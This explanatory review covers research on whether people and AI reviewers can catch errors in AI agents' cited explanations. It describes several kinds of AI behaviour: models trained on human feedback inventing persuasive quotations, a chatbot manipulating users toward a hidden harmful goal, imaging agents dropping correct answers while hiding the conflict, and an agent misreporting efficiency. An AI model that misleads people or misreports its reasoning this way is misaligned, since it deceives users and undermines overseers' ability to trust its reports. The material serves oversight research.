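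Fan and colleagues emphasize that trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) and right ones (4.59). But these averages cover only the 65% of ratings that participants attributed to the explanation. When participants relied on their own knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Leaving out these ratings removes many of the cases in which people were best able to spot an error. Across all ratings, average trust was about 4.43 for wrong answers and 4.81 for right ones, a gap of 0.38, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. If people had accepted or rejected answers according to their trust, they would have been barely able to tell wrong answers from right ones, with a d' of roughly 0.2.

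The gap depended heavily on the question.

| Questions | Trust when wrong | Trust when right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
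| Biology and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

People could often rely on what they knew when the questions were easy, but on hard questions they had little except the explanation, and they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. An overseer is usually in a similar position to people facing the hard questions, since a buyer who already knew which valve to order would not need the agent.

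### Citations that nobody could open

In nearly every subject, readers trusted explanations with citations or statistics more than explanations that referred only to patterns the model had learned. The two explanation styles with the largest gaps (+0.91 and +0.86) both included citations or statistics.

Those two figures are weak evidence. Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations, which gave 126 combinations. Each combination received an average of about 45 ratings for wrong answers and 15 for right ones. With so few ratings, the largest of the 126 gaps would be around +0.9 by chance even if every combination worked equally well. Explanations with equations or proofs had even fewer ratings because they appeared only in mathematics and logic. They account for five of the ten largest gaps and all ten of the smallest. The general advantage of citations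 and statistics is more believable because it is based on far more ratings.

Participants had almost no chance to check a citation. In a sample task, the AI answered that the epiglottis keeps food out of the larynx by moving upward, and the explanation cited a well-known physiology textbook by title, authors and ISBN, with no link. The epiglottis folds downward, so a reader with the book at hand might have caught the error. But the survey displayed a warning whenever someone left the page, and the researchers excluded nine people who left it more than five times. These measures were meant to keep participants attentive, but they would also have discouraged people from looking up sources and may have excluded some who did.

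The experiment therefore shows how much readers trust a citation because of its appearance. It did not measure decisions, and readers rated their trust in the explanation rather than their willingness to act on the answer. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, a far higher share than most overseers would see.

### Which readers noticed

Fan and colleagues conclude that younger people, people with less formal education and people who trust AI are the most vulnerable. The evidence for the first two groups is reasonable. The gap was −0.14 for participants aged 18 to 24, between −0.48 and −0.60 for each age group from 25 to 64, and −1.07 for those 65 or older, though there were only five of them. It was −0.26 for participants with a high school diploma, −0.19 for those with some college, −0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree and −0.59 for those with a master's. Some participants came from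 a US university, so many of the youngest were probably partway through college, which makes the effects of age and education hard to separate.

The finding about trust in AI is doubtful. People who strongly trusted AI at the start distinguished best between right and wrong answers, with a gap of −1.17, the most negative of any trust group. They also trusted wrong answers less on average (4.61) than people who only somewhat trusted AI (4.80). The strongly trusting group had only about five people.

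### Training on human approval

Training can also produce convincing wrong answers, even without an attacker. Developers have long used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This process may reward errors that raters can't recognize.

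In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models of about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, gave them the passage and the model's argument, and paid them twice as much for a correct judgment. For the programming task, ten students judged whether programs worked, and could write and run their own tests.

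| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it changed how they argued. Before training, a model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more persuasive. In one case, a trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". It also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and these misled even evaluators who compared them with the passage.

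The programming result resembles the coding defects that passed automatic checks. Evaluators wrote only a few simple tests per program, and the reward also depended on simple tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program and rejected the original model's, although the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the original model's passed 58.3%.

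Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found what they consider major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and especially likely to produce models that exploit the reward. When they fixed these in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

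The bugs affect the explanation for the models' behavior more than the findings about evaluators' judgments. In the reading task, evaluators accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, even with the source in front of them and money at stake. This is still useful evidence about how people respond to convincing errors, but it no longer shows that ordinary training produces such errors. Neither paper settles what happens in the much larger models behind current agents, whose developers also use other kinds of reward.

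### Warning people about manipulation

Software might point out manipulative explanations that people can't recognize themselves. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface called DISARM to do this. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. All participants sent seven to ten messages to the same chatbot, and 238 of them used DISARM.

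After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the tool tagged each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When the user clicked on a reply, DISARM highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the tactic's name and the hidden goal it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

The chatbot tried to convince participants of a statement, and they rated how true they thought it was from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Belief rose by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% smaller increase (a difference of 0.50 standard deviations). Participants' confidence in their ratings rose by about 11 points in both groups. Participants who used DISARM also thought worse of the chatbot and its advice.

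| Rating from 1 to 7 | Difference with DISARM, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is ethical | −0.85 |
| It had good intentions | −0.84 |
| It is reliable | −0.78 |
| It is capable | −0.52 |
| I plan to act on the advice | −0.52 |
| The advice is biased | +0.67 |

DISARM clearly protected people from this chatbot, but the experiment can't show whether it helped them tell manipulation from honest advice. Every participant faced a manipulative chatbot, so distrust was always the right response, and the experiment couldn't measure false alarms, where people distrust honest advice. A banner warning that every chatbot lies might have protected participants just as well.

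The other ratings are only suggestive. Participants were selective in marking the chatbot down, lowering their opinion of its ethics more than their opinion of its ability. But the belief that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests at heart also fell in both groups by the end of the study, and it fell further among people who had used DISARM. Some distrust seems to have spread to systems that had done nothing wrong.

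DISARM also had information that no real product would have, because the chatbot planned each tactic before it wrote a reply and the interface read the plan. Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two researchers who labeled 100 replies agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). A detector that poor would put warnings on honest and manipulative replies at similar rates, so it would only make readers more suspicious of both.

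Few people asked for evidence even when they knew about the manipulation. In the 1,927 messages from participants who used DISARM, they showed no resistance in 40.5%, disputed what the chatbot had said in 28.4%, and asked for sources or proof in only 21 messages (1.1%).

### Does each citation make lying harder?

There is a reasonable argument that citations should constrain a deceiver. A bare assertion gives the reader nothing to check, but a citation can turn out to be false. Someone who wants to defend a bad purchase with five invented certificates takes five risks instead of one. Suppose the buyer checks each citation with a probability of 10%, and a check exposes a false one 90% of the time. The chance of catching at least one of k false citations is then:

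1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.90)^k

This comes to 9% for one false citation, 38% for five and 61% for ten.

But the deceiver decides how many of the citations are false. If a report needs only one false citation, adding true ones makes a buyer with limited time less likely to open the false one. The deceiver may not need any false citations. An agent can defend a poor supplier by citing a genuine certificate and omitting the recall, just as the trained model in the reading task picked real fragments of the passage. Every citation the buyer checks is then genuine, so the chance of exposing the deception through the citations is zero for any k.

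Citations make deception harder only if the reader can open the sources and has time to open enough of them. The deception must also depend on something that a source would contradict, and that source must be outside the deceiver's control, unlike a page the supplier planted.

| Experiment | Evidence offered | Could people check it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Stated reasons | They could judge the logic, but the feedback had no links | Belief |
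| Fan and colleagues | Citations, statistics or proofs in some explanations | Hardly, since leaving the page triggered a warning | Trust |
| Wen and colleagues, reading task | Quotations, some of them invented | Yes, but they had only three minutes | Acceptance of wrong answers |
| Smith and colleagues | Advice in conversation | They could ask for sources but rarely did | Belief and trust |

The reading task came closest to meeting the conditions. Nobody had tampered with the passage, and an evaluator could expose an invented quotation by checking it against the text. But the average passage was about 5,000 tokens long, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read, and the evaluators used up their three minutes on both models' answers. Nobody has repeated the task without a time limit, so it is unclear how many of the invented quotations evaluators would have caught with more time.

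The experiment with Theta met the conditions better, because its links led to independent pages, but nobody in it was trying to deceive the participants. None of these experiments tested the claim properly. To do that, researchers would have to give people the same deceptive explanation with and without sources they can open, and let the deceiver choose the sources.

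## AI systems that review cited reasoning

Agents now produce work faster than people can check it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that programmers finish tasks about 56% faster with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and someone still has to review the extra code. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues add in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) that records of agents' runs have become too numerous, long and complex for people to grade. So organizations are starting to have a second model review the first one's output, for example in code review, content moderation and compliance checks.

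An AI reviewer can read all 113 links in a long report every time, while the people in the earlier experiments mostly left the sources unopened. Its usefulness then depends on whether it can tell a corrupted decision from a sound one.

### Detailed traces and wrongful rejections

Chen and colleagues tested whether a thorough-looking reasoning trace makes an AI reviewer more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. They built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The AI reviewer saw this request, four restaurants, seven review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation, which either met all three requirements or failed exactly one. The wrong recommendation was a restaurant where, according to one excerpt, a poor meal for two had cost $80.

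Within a task, only the trace and the labels on the excerpts varied. The reviewer saw no trace, a four-step summary, a walkthrough of every requirement, or the same walkthrough with an added claim that the assistant had re-examined one requirement. For wrong recommendations, this was the requirement that the restaurant failed, so the claim was false. In half the judgments, each excerpt had a label naming the restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgments. The instructions warned the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and told them to check its claims against the evidence.

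The traces did not keep reviewers from catching errors. Reviewers rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations when they saw no trace and 100% when they saw the most detailed trace. In 98% of these rejections, the reviewer named the requirement that the restaurant had failed, which suggests that reviewers were not simply rejecting everything.

Reviewers also rejected many correct recommendations, and more of them as the trace became more detailed.

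| Correct work rejected | No labels, no trace | No labels, most detailed trace | Labels, no trace | Labels, most detailed trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, the rates for the other two reviewers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, but neither trend was statistically significant. Across all five models, each step up in detail raised the odds of wrongly rejecting correct work by about 44%, so three steps roughly tripled them. Length alone probably doesn't explain this, because the longest trace was no more harmful than the second longest.

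Without labels, the reviewers' average d' stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58. They became more inclined to reject recommendations, but there was no sign that they got worse at telling good ones from bad. However, their hit rate was nearly perfect, which makes d' hard to measure. At a false-alarm rate of 60%, a reviewer whose d' had dropped by half a point would still catch about 99% of the errors, so a modest loss of ability could have gone unnoticed.

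Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of all recommendations are wrong, a detailed trace is worth using only when a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. Errors are usually rarer than that. If 20 of 1,000 purchases are corrupted, then at the same miss and false-alarm rates, a detailed trace would lead to 0.3 fewer missed errors and about 206 more false alarms. A missed error would then have to do more than 700 times as much harm as a false alarm for the trace to be worth using.

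An organization could try to catch the false alarms by sending low-confidence rejections to a person. This might work for Gemma, whose average confidence was 75.6 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3 when it correctly accepted one. It is less likely to work for Qwen, whose averages were 94.4 and 94.9.

### What the labels fixed

Without labels, there were 592 wrongful rejections, and in about 60% of them the reviewer explained that it couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. This was a fair complaint. With labels, it disappeared, and wrongful rejections fell to 342.

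However, the total fell by only 250, though the complaint had accounted for about 355 rejections. Based on the published percentages, rejections made because no review positively confirmed a requirement rose from about 60 to about 170. Some reviewers apparently found a different reason to reject the same work. More detailed traces still increased wrongful rejections when every excerpt had a label, as the table shows.

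These results are encouraging for the valve buyer's misread certificate, if the AI reviewer can see the certificate itself. In every task, the models could see the excerpt that exposed the error, so the experiment shows that a confident trace doesn't make these models ignore contrary evidence they can see. It did not test concealed errors, such as a forged certificate or a hidden instruction on a page that the agent never cited.

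### False notes about code

Models are easier to mislead when the false claim comes from a tool. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to decide whether C or C++ functions had security flaws. The models also received notes from static analysis software, which examines code without running it. Each function had a vulnerable version and a repaired one. The researchers gave some vulnerable versions a false assurance that the missing safety check was present, and some repaired versions a false alarm that it was missing. The full study covered 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

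A model could refute either kind of note by reading the function. One assurance cited line 12 as the check that a number isn't negative, but line 12 only ended the function. In terms of the six premises, the cited source existed but did not support the claim.

DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when it had true notes about the relevant operations, and 64% when it had false assurances. Four of the seven models the researchers tested later lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations. DeepSeek's model correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions when it had false alarms, up from 67% with true notes, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

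The same model disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao had it check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. The model could therefore refute most false assurances, but often didn't dispute them unless it was made to check each one. False assurances may still be somewhat harder to refute. Among 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false alarm about 48 of the repaired versions, but every false assurance about only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

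Printing the cited line of code next to each note did not help, even though the line contradicted the false note. Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. One call to the model checked every claim, and a second call audited the function with a list of the claims that had failed. On new functions with false assurances, this method raised the share of flaws that DeepSeek's model found from 54% to 66%. A second model's gain of 6 percentage points was not statistically significant.

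### Agents that abandon a correct answer

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes a pilot with 20 medical images and four Claude models. Each model first answered a yes-or-no question about an image. The researchers then gave it a false finding, either as the output of an image analysis tool or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and asked again. The table covers only cases in which the first answer was right.

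| Model | Abandoned the right answer, tool | Abandoned the right answer, radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the radiologist's name, because the user's message always included the radiologist's finding, whereas the model saw the tool's finding only if it called the tool. Sonnet 5 called the tool in 8 of its 15 cases and gave in to the finding in 3 of those 8. Deferring to a radiologist can also be sensible, and the pilot had no condition in which the radiologist was right.

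The models' explanations are more worrying for an overseer. When a model changed its answer, its explanation almost never mentioned a conflict, according to an AI judge whose labels no person checked. For example, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of a patient's diaphragm had a normal dome shape. After reading the false finding, it wrote that the dome shape was gone and that it agreed with the radiologist. Someone who saw only the second explanation would think the model had relied on the image.

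A tool's output sometimes influences AI models more than a person's statement does. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, corrupted the results of web searches, reports from other AI agents and calculations. Six models used a wrong number in 40.2% of their final answers when it came from a code-running tool, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. A computer may reasonably be expected to do arithmetic better than a model, but the models could often solve these problems without the tool.

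Search results had a larger effect. Across 14 models, a plausible false answer in the results appeared in the final answer 68.0% of the time, and 56.4% of the time for questions that a model had answered correctly without searching. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the false answers.

Reading the trace would have helped in some of these cases. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong calculation, their traces mentioned a conflict 88% and 96% of the time. But only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted corrupted search results or calculations included a warning for the user. OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, and the summaries for two GPT models mentioned a conflict in 4% to 15% of cases.

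It is unclear whether stronger models are more resistant. In the imaging pilot, the newest models resisted the tool best. But *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that, among agents using a graph neural network (a model that makes predictions about items linked in a network), stronger agents adopted its output more completely.

### Reviewers with a misleading note

Brown and colleagues tested reviewers that could gather evidence by running code, querying databases and opening files. They had each of four models judge whether an agent had completed its task, then repeated the review with a false note that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a model's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task.

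In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The reviewer confirmed that all 200 had arrived, then failed the agent anyway because of the expert's supposed finding. A panel of three models judged that in 67% to 75% of the two Claude reviewers' changed verdicts, the reviewer had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overridden it. The Claude reviewers were also more likely to change their verdicts when they had investigated for longer, though harder cases might explain both the longer investigations and the changed verdicts.

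Making the reviewer cite specific evidence for every requirement hardly helped. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 16%. A warning not to defer to earlier reviews reduced that share to 5%. But the warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%, so it worked partly by making the reviewer ignore notes in general.

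### Why the direction differs

Detailed traces made reviewers reject more correct work, and false notes about code made them miss flaws. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, notes that wrongly reported failure did more damage than notes that wrongly reported success on four of the five task sets.

These results may depend on what it takes to refute each claim. One bad review is enough to disprove a trace's claim that a restaurant meets every requirement, so reviewers caught the errors. But no single review can prove such a claim, and suspicious reviewers rejected correct work for lack of proof. A note that some requirement remains unmet is harder to disprove, because the reviewer has to confirm that every requirement is met. With code, a reviewer can disprove a false alarm by finding one safety check, but has to establish that the check is absent to disprove an assurance that the code is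 safe.

The exception among the five sets of tasks was SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repairs, where false reports of success did more damage than false reports of failure. This fits the same explanation, because the agents' records included passing tests, which a reviewer could use to disprove a false report of failure.

The source of the claim probably matters too. The restaurant reviewers knew that the trace came from the assistant they were checking, and they had been warned about its mistakes. The code auditors received the false notes as the output of an analysis tool. No experiment has varied the source separately from how hard the claim is to refute.

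### Citations as a sign of authority

The mere presence of a citation could also influence a model. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. The claims came with no citation, a real one or a fabricated one. The citations gave only an author, a publication and a year, so the models had no source text to read.

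Fabricated citations made three of the seven models slightly more likely to go along with false claims, by up to 4.6 percentage points. They made three others less likely to do so, by 6.5 to 13.9 points, and had almost no effect on the seventh. They had a larger effect on true claims, which all seven models got wrong more often, by between 3 points (DeepSeek V3.2) and 22 points (Llama 3.1 8B).

With fabricated citations, Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate on true claims rose from 32% to 47%. Its error rate on false claims fell by 6.5 points, to about 10.5% assuming it started at the model's usual 17%. If rejecting a false claim counts as a hit, d' (the ability to tell true claims from false ones) barely changed, from 1.4 to 1.3, while c (the bias toward accepting or rejecting) fell from −0.2 to −0.6. Like the detailed traces, the citations mostly made the model more likely to reject claims.

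Two of the models Khurana and colleagues tested had higher error rates on false claims with no citation than on true claims with fabricated citations, although the paper describes the latter as the worst condition for every model. Gemma 3 4B's error rate was 42% on the uncited false claims and 24% on the true claims with fabricated citations. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rates were 19% and 16%.

The term "fabricated" may also mislead, because real citations increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. A model that objected to a law journal as the source for a chemical fact might have seemed to deny the fact itself. The publication's prestige made no consistent difference.

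### Organizing the evidence

An AI reviewer may also fail because the relevant evidence is scattered through a long record. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to measure how well models find decisions that a user ought to verify, along with the evidence for them. It has three parts with 100 examples each:

- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted requirements from a software project's documentation, and the reviewer must find behavior in the code that the documents no longer specify.
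- In SilentSwap, they changed five behaviors in a project so that the code contradicts its documentation but still passes the existing tests.
- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions with coding agents. The record stops just before the user objected to something, and the reviewer must identify the decision that caused the objection.

The Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph is meant to help the reviewer. Ordinary software builds it without a language model. The software first splits the record into pieces of evidence, each with its original text and location. It then groups the pieces that belong to one activity into a "behavior". For example, if an agent deletes saved data during a cleanup, the behavior contains the user's request, the command that deleted the data, and the agent's reply. For source code, a behavior consists of a condition, an operation, and a result. Finally, the software groups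 related behaviors, links the groups, and shows the reviewer the relevant parts with their sources.

The table gives averages of eight models' published scores, on scales from 0 to 1. "Raw" means the model read the original material.

| Part | Identifying the decision, raw | With graph | Locating the evidence, raw | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
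| FeedbackTrace | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The graph helped more with locating evidence than with understanding what had happened, especially on SilentSwap. Every example in this test contained something to find, so the test could not measure false alarms. For each part, Sun and colleagues therefore gave three models 50 examples with a decision worth reporting and 50 without one. These are the results for the real sessions in FeedbackTrace, with d' calculated from the published rates.

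| Reviewer | Hits, raw | False alarms, raw | d' | Hits, graph | False alarms, graph | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 0.1 | 94% | 84% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 0.3 | 58% | 30% | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 0.3 | 54% | 16% | 1.1 |

Here the reviewers got better at telling the two kinds of session apart, since hits rose and false alarms fell. The samples are small, and even with the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 84% of the sessions with nothing worth reporting.

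The reviewer had already seen the necessary evidence in most of the remaining failures, so better retrieval alone would not have prevented them. Such cases made up 74% to 81% of three models' failures on SpecGAP and all of their failures on FeedbackTrace.

Sun and colleagues also added the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, the agent had to check that a program could contact an online service. All four checks passed, but only because the program had reused a stored response. Codex reported that the service worked when it ran without the graph, but with the graph it found the stored response and told the user that the live connection remained untested. The researchers ran each task only once per condition, and the version with the graph also had checklists and automatic prompts to review its work, so the difference may not be due to the graph alone.

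## Ways of showing evidence that make errors easier to catch

People seldom open the sources behind an answer, perhaps partly because reading them often takes nearly as much effort as answering the question again. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice that depends on how much effort checking takes. A person can accept an AI system's answer, check it, or do the task alone, and tends to pick whichever gives the best result for the effort. Accepting takes no effort, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. They argue that many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as long as doing the task. In one, people guessed the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient,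 which were just as hard to judge.

They tested the idea by asking participants which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer. Others also saw its path highlighted, and whenever the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it led people to accept fewer wrong answers in 50 by 50 mazes. In later experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned them more money.

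The same reasoning gives a rough rule for the valve buyer:

value of a check = p·h·L − C

Suppose a purchase has a 2% chance of being corrupted, a check has a 90% chance of exposing the fault, and accepting a corrupted purchase would lose the factory €20,000. A check is then worth up to €360 (0.02 × 0.9 × €20,000). Opening all 113 links in a long report takes about four hours, or €240 at €60 an hour. That is still worthwhile for the factory, but the buyer has to do the work. A display that leads straight to the relevant line of the certificate would cut the cost of checking to a few euros.

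Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the stronger claim that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. They reviewed 29 tasks from earlier experiments and judged that the explanation allowed this in five. In all five, people working with the AI system did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination was no better than the person or the system alone. In the remaining three it was better, but it was also better when people saw only the system's answers and confidence scores. The pattern may be less clear than it looks, because Fok and Weld made these judgments knowing how each experiment had turned out.

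Fok and Weld think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. The one exception they name for extracted text is a short factual question answered from a trusted source. They also consider an explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant to the decision it supports, which is reasonable for a single fact but less so for a choice among five suppliers.

Readers could trust the maze drawings because nobody had tampered with them. If someone had erased a wall, a careful reader could trace the path and find nothing wrong. A planted certificate can mislead a careful reader in the same way.

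### Links from a claim to the step that produced it

Chatbots that analyze data often show the reader the program they ran. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* describes an alternative for people who don't read code. In its main example, a chatbot reports that 31.30% of an online shop's South African mobile users drop out between filling a cart and starting to pay, but the reader can't tell what the 31.30% is a share of.

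In the paper's method, the agent analyzes the data by calling software tools, which record each filter and calculation, with its result, in a table. The model doesn't write these entries, but it chooses which ones to cite for each figure in its answer. A reader who points at the 31.30% sees that it is the difference between the 67.3% of all these visitors who filled a cart and the 36% who reached the checkout. As a share of only those who filled a cart, the figure would be 46.5%.

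Two experiments tested these citations, each with 90 people whose work involved data analysis. Participants rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw only the claims, a third also saw program code and its output, and a third saw the citations. All the claims in the first experiment were correct. In the second, four of the ten were wrong. One of these presented a figure for shoppers of all ages as if it covered only those aged 45 to 70.

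| | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, correct claims | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, incorrect claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

The −2.17 reflects the effect of red marks as well as the citation. For incorrect claims, the interface had already colored both the claim and the conflicting figure red. The researchers had prepared these marks to flag every error and no correct claims. The result therefore shows that people believe correct marks. They also stayed confident in the correct claims, so the marks didn't just make them suspicious of everything.

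The code group's ratings are better evidence about checking, because nothing was marked for them. They rated the incorrect claims 1.6 points lower than people without an explanation did, although 16 of the 30 were beginners at coding or had never coded. No group saw incorrect claims with unmarked citations, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 2.2-point difference came from the clearer steps and how much from the red marks.

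In a real product, a second agent would place the marks and would sometimes be wrong. Any error it missed would appear in blue, the color of a confirmed claim. Suppose a reader rejects 40% of incorrect claims without marks, but follows the colors when there are marks. The marks then help only if the second agent catches more than 40% of the errors.

### Showing what an answer left out

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows what an answer omitted as well as what it used. The interface splits a chatbot's answer and the scientific papers behind it into individual claims, then matches them. Teal cards show claims from the papers that the answer included, and red cards show relevant claims that it left out. For the valve buyer, a red card might show the safety recall that the agent didn't mention, if the recall was among the documents the interface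 searched.

The team tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers at NASA. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with a chatbot that showed the source passage behind a sentence.

| | Source passages | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the draft (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
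| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust in the model and usability fell significantly, but participants' confidence and the amount they edited the model's text did not change significantly.

Lack of time probably explains part of this. The researchers suggested 20 minutes per task, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a question. More than half of the participants mentioned time constraints, and one wrote that having so little time made them depend on the AI more. Some also found PaperTrail cluttered on a laptop screen. An interface can therefore show more evidence and still make verification take more effort.

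The study can't show whether PaperTrail helped people catch errors. It measured how many words they changed, so rewriting a sound paragraph would affect the score far more than correcting one wrong number. The researchers also didn't plant known errors in the drafts. The interface can miss omissions too, because its method for extracting claims found only 62% of the reference claims in one test collection and 88% in another.

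Rasheed and colleagues propose a way to measure one kind of omission:

contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the agent reports / all conflicts between its sources

If the supplier's page conflicts with three other pages the agent read, and the report mentions one of these conflicts, the score is one third. But the measure covers only sources the agent retrieved. An agent that never searched for recalls has no such conflict to report, so agents could avoid bad scores by searching less. Rasheed and colleagues also propose measuring audit effort, the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. This would reveal displays that are complete but too slow to use. Their paper is a proposal and does not test whether either measure helps overseers.

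Rasheed and colleagues give an example of an error that links between claims and evidence could expose. An agent called The AI Scientist was trying to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks. Its method used 23% more computation, but the agent still reported better efficiency, citing higher accuracy. Rasheed and colleagues warn that AI reviewers often miss such errors because they work from the same evidence as the writer and mostly check whether the report is internally consistent.

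### The shortest passage that gives the same answer

Another way to reduce the cost of verification is to give the reader less to read. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, worked with journalists who use a language model to extract the names of officers from police records and often check its answers by reading dozens of pages. Their tool, BLIP, searches for a passage that meets two conditions:

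1. Given only this passage, the same model gives the same answer.
2. Removing any one sentence from the passage changes the answer.

BLIP divides the document into blocks, discards those the model doesn't need for its answer, and then removes sentences from the rest until it can remove no more. For scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, the remaining passage was 3% to 4% of the text, and finding it cost about 1.3 times as much as answering the original question. Asking a model which sentences it had used was less reliable, since the sentences it named reproduced the answer in only 53% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

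In one study, eight people rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness and passages from an ordinary search 3.1. They did not have to tell right answers from wrong ones, so their ratings don't show whether the passages help people detect errors.

A passage can also contain an answer without supporting it. For example, a model asked when a paper appeared might take the right year from a reference list entry that happens to have the same date. In the study, one passage named an "involved officer" but left it unclear whether he had used force. BLIP can return several passages, so the reader can reject a poor one and look at the next.

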